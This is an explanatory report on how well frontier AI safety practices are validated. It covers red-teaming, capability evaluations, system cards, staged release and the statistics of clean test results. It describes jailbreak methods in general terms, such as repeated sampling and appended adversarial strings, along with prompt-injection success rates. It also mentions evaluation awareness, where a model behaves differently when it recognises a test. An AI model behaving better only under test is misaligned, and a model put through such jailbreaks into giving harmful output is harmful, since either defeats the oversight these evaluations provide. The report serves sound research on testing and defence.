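# How much empirical validation stands behind common frontier AI safety practices

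## The practices and what validating them would mean

Frontier AI safety practices are the routines that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models follow to find dangerous behaviour, limit it and report it to outsiders. These models write software, answer expert-level scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone break into a network or build a weapon. Red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations, model and system cards, and staged release appear in most accounts of how the companies handle that danger. Companies use all four routinely, and some jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. But wide use is weak evidence that a practice works, and there is much less research on whether these four work than their popularity would suggest.

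### The four practices

In red-teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the failures. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, and computer-security specialists later borrowed it for simulated break-ins. An AI developer asks employees or outside experts to get harmful output from a model, for example by disguising a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The developer then uses the successful attacks to retrain the model or design filters. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments set up after a summit in 2023, lists adaptability as a key advantage of red-teaming, because attackers can tailor their attempts to the system they are testing, which a fixed test does not allow.

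A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations developed from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Around 2023, developers and outside testers began to build such tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and the ability of a model to copy itself onto other computers. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use of a deployed model, can also hide its abilities. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) therefore suggests giving outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, since users may later find a way around them. The UK government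 claims that both evaluations and red-teaming lead to better-informed decisions about training, securing and deploying models.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, covering its uses, limits and tests. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short standard template, which developers have since filled in unevenly. Frontier companies now tend to publish a longer system card, which covers the whole product and its safeguards. The UK government compares this kind of reporting to the leaflet in a medicine packet. It expects the reporting to help users choose, show governments what companies are building and raise public trust.

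Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, by model size, user group or time. Software companies have long tried out early versions with a few customers, and OpenAI made the idea prominent in AI in 2019 by releasing successively larger versions of its text model GPT-2. The argument for staged release is that a developer who starts with small or reversible steps can notice harm before it becomes too large to undo. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. More recently, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026) that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The public launch followed on July 9.

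### How far they have spread

The UK government's 2023 paper listed nine optional processes for companies that were about to publish their safety policies: responsible capability scaling, model evaluations and red-teaming, model reporting, security controls, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on AI risks, monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine that July. Responsible capability scaling, which included the advice to deploy on a small scale first, has since become the most visible of the nine. It developed into the safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties test results to required safeguards or to limits on release.

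Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, sorts the contents of twelve companies' frameworks into nine elements and counts how many frameworks include each.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
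| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards, but only seven say they will test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. The value of the test results depends on this element more than on any other.

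The *International AI Safety Report* also uses the number twelve, but for two different claims. In its November 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that at least twelve companies had frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. The full report of February 2026 has twelve companies publishing or updating frameworks during 2025. The dated list of versions that Zhu (2026) compiled for *Silent Revision* fits the earlier wording better, because ten of the twelve companies have a version from 2025, while those of Magic and Naver were still from 2024. Zhu still counted twelve companies in September 2026. Six of them revised their frameworks in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

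The practice of publishing a safety framework has stopped spreading to new companies, at least for now. Twenty companies have signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include publishing a framework. In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six of them had published nothing and that IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, was still urging Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish one. Legal requirements may lead more companies to publish. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for much the same.

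Although the count has stayed steady, the commitments themselves have changed. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. For instance, Meta's 2026 framework replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models in its high-risk tier. The 75% figure excludes at least 151 newly added commitments, and a language model did much of the coding, with Zhu as the only human coder, so the figure is better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their exact size. The Future of Life Institute reaches a similar view by a different method, concluding that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

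All of this concerns what companies have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. That is about as thorough as a reading of the documents can be, but a framework could get the top score on every criterion without making anyone safer.

### Four questions to ask of a practice

Validating a safety practice means showing that it does what people rely on it to do. This involves four separate questions: whether the practice measures what it claims to measure, whether its results predict later behaviour or harm, whether those results change decisions, and whether those decisions reduce harm.

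Suppose a red-teamer persuades a model to explain how to make a poison. The explanation may not be dangerous, because it may be fluent but chemically wrong, or it may repeat what any library book contains. The tester has then measured the model's willingness to talk about poison and learned little about the danger. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test, for example, has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe the same fault in AI benchmarks. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right through shortcuts, and the score then overstates the model's ability.

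Even if the recipe is correct, the tester may have needed forty hours and a chemistry degree to extract it, and it remains open whether anyone will do this outside the test. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result forecasts what happens elsewhere. The 2026 report describes a case where it was lacking. Researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks may well have measured what they were built to measure, but their scores did not predict these errors. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes forecasting even harder because the model may then behave differently during the test.

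The developer can then respond to the finding by retraining the model, adding a filter or delaying the release, or it can record the result and change nothing. There is good evidence that results sometimes change decisions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons. The companies acted as a precaution, so these cases are evidence that results affect decisions (the third question) but leave open whether the tests predict harm (the second). Even a perfectly predictive test could leave a release unchanged if the developer has no procedure connecting the crossing of a risk threshold to a decision about deployment, which the Future of Life Institute reports is the case at xAI.

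If the developer adds a filter that blocks the recipe, whether fewer people come to harm depends on what the would-be poisoner does next. They might rephrase the request, turn to another company's model, or download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. The November 2025 update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. There may also have been no poisoner, in which case the filter mainly affects chemistry students. Counting blocked requests does not show which of these happened.

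The same questions apply to the other practices, with small changes. For a system card, the first question is whether the card describes the model accurately, and the third is whether any customer or regulator chose differently after reading it. For staged release, the answer to the second question depends on who the early users are. A few trusted partners may use a model so differently from the public that a preview without problems is weak evidence about how the launch will go.

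### Control groups, outputs and outcomes

Answering the fourth question requires a comparison with what would have happened without the practice. The standard tool for this is a control group, which consists of people or models that don't get the thing under study but otherwise resemble those that do. If poisonings fall after a company installs a filter, the filter may be the cause, or poisonings may have been falling anyway. A control group shows what would have happened without the filter. Randomly assigning members to the groups is the best protection against hidden differences between them.

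The same logic applies within an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, points out that a search engine can also return instructions for making explosives, and advises evaluators in many cases to measure what the AI system adds beyond web search. In a trial with people, one group attempts a task with the model and another with only a search engine, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. The result depends heavily on which tools the control group has. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares OpenAI's models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. A tester who chose present-day web search, which includes AI answers, could find less uplift from the same model.

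Safety practices are rarely tested against a control group. The leading developers all red-team their flagship models, and GPT-5.6, for example, was not also released in an untested version that would have shown what the testing prevented. Companies and their assessors therefore rely on outputs, which are the things an organisation produces, such as tests run, attackers hired and pages published. Critics who call red-teaming security theatre are accusing companies of offering these outputs in place of outcomes, the real-world changes the outputs are meant to bring about, which here means harm avoided. The November 2025 update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

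Some measurements fall between counting tests and measuring outcomes. Attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks judged to have produced harmful output, is more informative about a safeguard than the number of tests run. According to the same update, the success rate of prompt-injection attacks, which use crafted inputs to get past a model's safeguards, had been falling, though sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. These rates measure how models hold up under test. Estimating outcomes would also require knowing how many people attack deployed models in earnest and what they do with the answers.

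### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the broadest review of this evidence, involved more than 100 experts. In February 2026, it concluded that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data: without incident reporting and monitoring, it is hard to tell how much the practices reduce risk or how consistently companies carry them out. The November 2025 update had said that the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards and safety frameworks together "remains uncertain" because of a shortage of shared measures for how safeguards perform in the real world.

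The reviewers rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they note that some attacks still defeat them. They also expect several imperfect layers of defence to protect better than one. They are more guarded about the four practices. Red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they get. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations whose validity is difficult to judge. There are few outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks and no standard audit, and the new laws are too recent for anyone to assess their effect on risk.

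A practice with "limited" evidence behind it can still prevent a great deal of harm, even if no one has measured the effect. The report synthesises studies published before December 2025 and ran no trials of its own. The gap in evidence was already known in 2023, when the UK government recommended evaluations but conceded in the same paper that it was unclear how reliable or predictive the methods were. Two years later, after developers had published many system cards, the reviewers were still asking for better access to data on how people use deployed models, most of which belongs to the developers.

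## What a clean test result can prove

A developer can work out much of what a safety test can show before running it. The calculation requires the number of trials, a guess at how often the harm occurs, and assumptions about how the trials relate to each other and to real use. It matters most for clean results, in which testers saw no harmful output, because companies cite these as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

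### The rule of three

Surgeons faced this problem in the 1990s, when they were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a short series can rule out very little. They used the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand: if none of n patients has an adverse event, we can be 95% confident that the event's true rate is at most about 3/n.

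If every trial has the same probability p of harm, independent of the others, then n trials in a row pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied this to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The true rate could still have been as high as four in 1,000 operations in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

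AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers often use to test language models, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule gives a limit of 3/520, or about 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or one in 174. If every conversation with the model contained a request like those in the test, a clean run would be compatible with up to 5,700 harmful answers per million conversations. Most conversations contain no such request. If one in a thousand does, the limit falls to about 5.7 per million, but a service with a billion conversations a day could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers daily. The one-in-a-thousand figure has to come from data on real use, because the test doesn't measure how often people make such requests.

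The limit is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be zero. A model that passes 100 prompts has an upper bound ten times higher than one that passes 1,000, but this doesn't make it ten times as dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper bound in later decisions to be conservative may make those decisions worse.

Developers usually test for many harms at once, which raises the chance that at least one ceiling is too low. With twenty separate 95% ceilings, that chance could be as high as 64%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses procedures that account for this. The simplest correction is to require 99.75% confidence for each of the twenty harms, which raises each ceiling from 3/n to roughly 6/n, or 1.2% for 520 prompts per harm.

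### Common harms and rare harms

The rule of three gives a ceiling, but someone deciding on a release may care more about how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur's answer compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers at a rate p₁, or it is acceptable and gives them at a lower rate p₀. An unsafe model passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

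[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

We update the odds that the model is unsafe by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety.

If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts (p₁) and an acceptable one on 0.05% (p₀), the unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts about 59% of the time and the acceptable one about 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. For someone who started at even odds, a clean result would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 138 prompts is enough to halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and a clean run on all 520 divides them by about 14.

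The table shows Kaur's figures, which assume that the acceptable model is half as harmful as the unsafe one. If the unsafe model has a 1% harm rate, it should give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing none would be surprising. If its rate is 0.01%, we would expect none from either model, so a clean result does little to tell them apart.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds 100-fold |
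|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column is the standard for a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is plenty for detecting a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests, but far too few for one that occurs once in ten thousand. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that such help is that rare.

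The ratio depends on the choice of p₀. Halving the harm rate is a modest improvement, so a sceptic could say that Kaur has made the two models hard to tell apart. If the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77 at a 0.1% harm rate. But the test still gives little evidence when harmful answers are rarer, since the ratio is 0.95 at a 0.01% rate.

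By the same arithmetic, a test that turns up a harmful answer can still be evidence that the model is acceptable. If the unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.5%, a single harmful answer in 520 favors the acceptable model, because the unsafe one should have produced about five. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence that the model is unsafe. On a logarithmic scale, that evidence is about 26 times as strong as the evidence of safety a clean run would have provided.

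### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

A test that unsafe models usually fail and acceptable models usually pass is a more efficient way to learn about a rare harm than sending more prompts. The formula still holds if p₁ is the chance that the whole test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and p₀ is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one.

Suppose a skilled red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold (0.1/0.9) after a single campaign. With a fixed set of prompts, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. If a second team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns by that team would lower the odds less than one by the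 first. Both teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To replace the 90% with a measured figure, testers must try the procedure on a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. The 10% is harder to measure because that requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Evaluation awareness could also make the control misleading, if the new model behaves better when it recognises a test and the control does not.

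Campaigns are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, preferably with a different person.

### Comparing attack success rates

Companies and researchers also use red-teaming to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. These claims usually rest on attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for (measurement validity).

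Their main example of incoherence is an earlier study of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The study tested both on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One jailbreak, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%. The other, which added a computer-generated string to the request, had a success rate of 31%. These rates aren't comparable, because the researchers sampled 392 answers per request for the first jailbreak and kept the most harmful-looking one, but sampled only one answer per request for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

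Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repetition could achieve without any jailbreak. They put 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of what looks like clever attacking may be repetition. Counting the best of many attempts is useful for describing a determined attacker, and counting a single attempt is closer to a casual user's experience, but the two kinds of results shouldn't be compared directly.

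Measurement validity can fail even when both sides count in the same way. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one in ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, though the original study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models. The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful, can also favour one model. In one of their worked examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still puts the success rate at 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it tends to miss harm in the first model's answers and to see harm that isn't there in the second's.

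A clean result is also weaker if the judge misses harmful answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the ceiling on the rate of harmful answers after 520 clean prompts doubles to more than 1.1%.

A developer that gets all of this right may still have too few prompts to compare two models, because detecting a difference between their harm rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur estimates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

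None of this applies to a red team that only wants to find failures, because a real failure is worth fixing even if no one can estimate how often it happens.

### Success and failure in capability tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations are lopsided in the same way. If a model breaks into a practice network without help, that proves it can, and later failures don't change this. If it doesn't get in, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of time, had poor tools or refused to try. Suppose a test set-up would bring out the skill in only one capable model in ten. A failure then lowers the odds that the model is capable by only 10%. Repeating the test won't help much if the set-up is what holds the model back.

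The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has shown how much a test result can depend on the model's token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the budget is the number it can use before the test stops. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Models solved around 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's earlier research had stopped at 2.5 million tokens per task, so all of these would have counted as failures.

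The effect varies by benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same tools and raised their inference budgets far above the usual levels. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields. They rose by only 0.3 points on each of two other benchmarks, one medical and one for software. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

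In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. A hacker can get this kind of feedback by running an exploit and seeing whether it works. Someone growing a pathogen may wait much longer for it, so the hacking results may not carry over to biology.

A tester can partly check for weak elicitation by plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or instructions might still raise the score. They also found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, partly by solving harder tasks, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

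*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. This seems right and easy to do, but it leaves a company with no upper bound on the model's capabilities on which to base a release. The paper concedes that this is the best argument for restricting access to a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that testers match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but says the appropriate amount of effort is still an open question because there is always some further way to improve a model's performance.

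### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both assume independent trials. Real test sets rarely meet this assumption, because many of their prompts come from the same few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the ceiling on the harm rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the ceiling is about 2%. These ceilings are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

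Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Because questions about the same passage are related, the true margin of error was three times what a naive calculation gave, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Safety prompts may cluster more or less than reading questions do. Miller's correction also needs a large sample, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals of this type fail on small clustered test sets. When a test finds no failures, the usual textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 520 refusals can't prove that the model never misbehaves.

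Asking the same question several times doesn't create independent trials. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The true rate per prompt is probably between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

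The rule of three still holds for the average harm rate when some prompts are more likely to produce harm than others, provided testers draw prompts at random from the requests that users will send and take one answer to each. But an attacker doesn't care about the average. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do. The average rate is 0.1%, and a test of 520 random prompts will include no harmful prompts 59% of the time. Anyone who finds a harmful prompt can use it successfully every time and post it online.

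Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate this danger from small tests. They calculated the probability that each query would produce harm, which can be tiny but is seldom zero, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities tended to grow in a regular way as they added queries, so they could fit a line through the ten highest in a small test and extend it to a large one. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can become high across many queries even when no single query is likely to produce one.

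A factor of ten is a wide margin, but accepting it is far better than treating "no harm observed" as "no harm". Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies. If real requests differ from test requests, a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in use, however many prompts the test includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, because most of those users weren't attackers. Comparing the test prompts with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

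## Experiments on human red-teaming

A failed attack's value as evidence depends on the attackers, so researchers have studied how much the way people run a red-teaming exercise affects its findings. They have also measured whether a model becomes harder to break after its developer fixes the problems attackers found. Few experiments of either kind exist, and the largest recent one used software instead of human attackers.

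### How instructions change the findings

Red-teamers usually start from written instructions about what harm to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some were a single sentence and others were more than five hundred words long. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and divided it into categories. Exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from casual online workers to licensed professionals. Two teams that report testing a system for the same harm may therefore have done very different work.

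Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they changed the instructions and kept the attacker and its method the same. They took five real sets of instructions from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, and the narrowest named a specific example, such as directions for making a particular poison. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave a usable result, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

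| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for detail combine opposite patterns for different types of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it was highest when the instructions included a specific example. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions covered physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while broad instructions let attackers look for weaker spots. Broad instructions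 may also have led to milder requests, and the success rate counts mild and severe harms equally.

The type of harm attempted mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. Switching to a different type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching models. Both effects are modest. At a success rate of 17%, a factor of 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%. The researchers' full statistical model, which includes the choice of target, explains only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

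The evidence in the table is better for harm and level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied, than for examples and definitions, which came with the original instructions. The comparison between instructions with and without examples therefore rests on five texts, and any other difference between those texts could explain the gap. The statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the results are, because the 20,812 attacks come from only 45 instruction sets. The main patterns held when a proprietary frontier model was used as the attacker and when it was used as the target, but both checks used the same five starting texts.

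A language model wrote the attacks in this experiment, after reading instructions taken from exercises with human participants. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording that a person might not notice. A person can also ask the organiser what a confusing definition means, or ignore it and follow a hunch. The effects on people could therefore be smaller, larger or in the opposite direction, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. Their review is better evidence about human red-teaming than their experiment. It shows that instructions differ widely and that many reports omit them, which is reason enough to publish the instructions with the results.

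### Judges that disagree

Findings also depend on how attacks are judged to have succeeded, and the judge is often a program. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging program.

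To find out how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from attacks on two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. For Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. The first author labelled every answer by hand and found success rates of 5.0% for Llama 3 and 4.2% for Llama 2.

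The judges that produced the two extreme figures gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable. The widely used HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, largely because it did not flag 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, but 32 of the answers it flagged were refusals, mostly of requests for help making bombs or other weapons. Someone using only one of these judges could have reported a difference between the models that barely appears in the hand labels.

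All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they split on 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered harmful. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the agreement is about failed attacks, and the success rate depends on the disputed cases. The rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. For one judge, which scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

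The judges were more useful for detecting large differences. All eight rated a second, much stronger attack at least 58 percentage points above the first. The hand labels are also an imperfect reference, because they come from one person who could not always tell whether a claim was false. Still, Feffer and colleagues relied on a single judge, and the differences in their table are only a few points. Using the same judge throughout removes some of the error, but not if the judge is more lenient towards some kinds of harm than others, as the HarmBench classifier was towards misinformation.

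Developers' own criteria can be more demanding than a check for refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters on inputs and outputs, a model grades each answer against a list of expected topics. The answer counts as sufficient only if it covers a minimum number of them. This comes closer to measuring useful help, but the result again depends on where the developer sets the minimum.

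### People and software as attackers

If software could find the same failures as people, developers could test far more cheaply. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform with 30 puzzles such as getting a model to reveal a secret. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. When manual attackers succeeded, they were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation.

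Both figures are hard to interpret because participants chose their own methods, and those who can program an attack may already be better attackers. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation. Under one of their starting rules, sessions with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. A participant who gave up after five tries would have lowered the manual success rate. The difference in speed is also misleading, because few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

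*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison of human and automated attacks. It reports a competition with more than 500 participants and an automated search run on 29 of the competition's scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. In each of the 29, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries each. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

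People collectively outperformed the software, but individually they did about as well as it did. For a model that anyone can use, the collective result is probably the better guide, because one person who succeeds can share the method with everyone else. A developer who hires five experts gets something closer to the individual result. The comparison also favored people, because the software had one run at each scenario while many people each started afresh. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have improved the software's results considerably. Comparing the cost of each success would be fairer than comparing the number of tries, because a person may think for an hour before making one try, while a program can make hundreds in that time.

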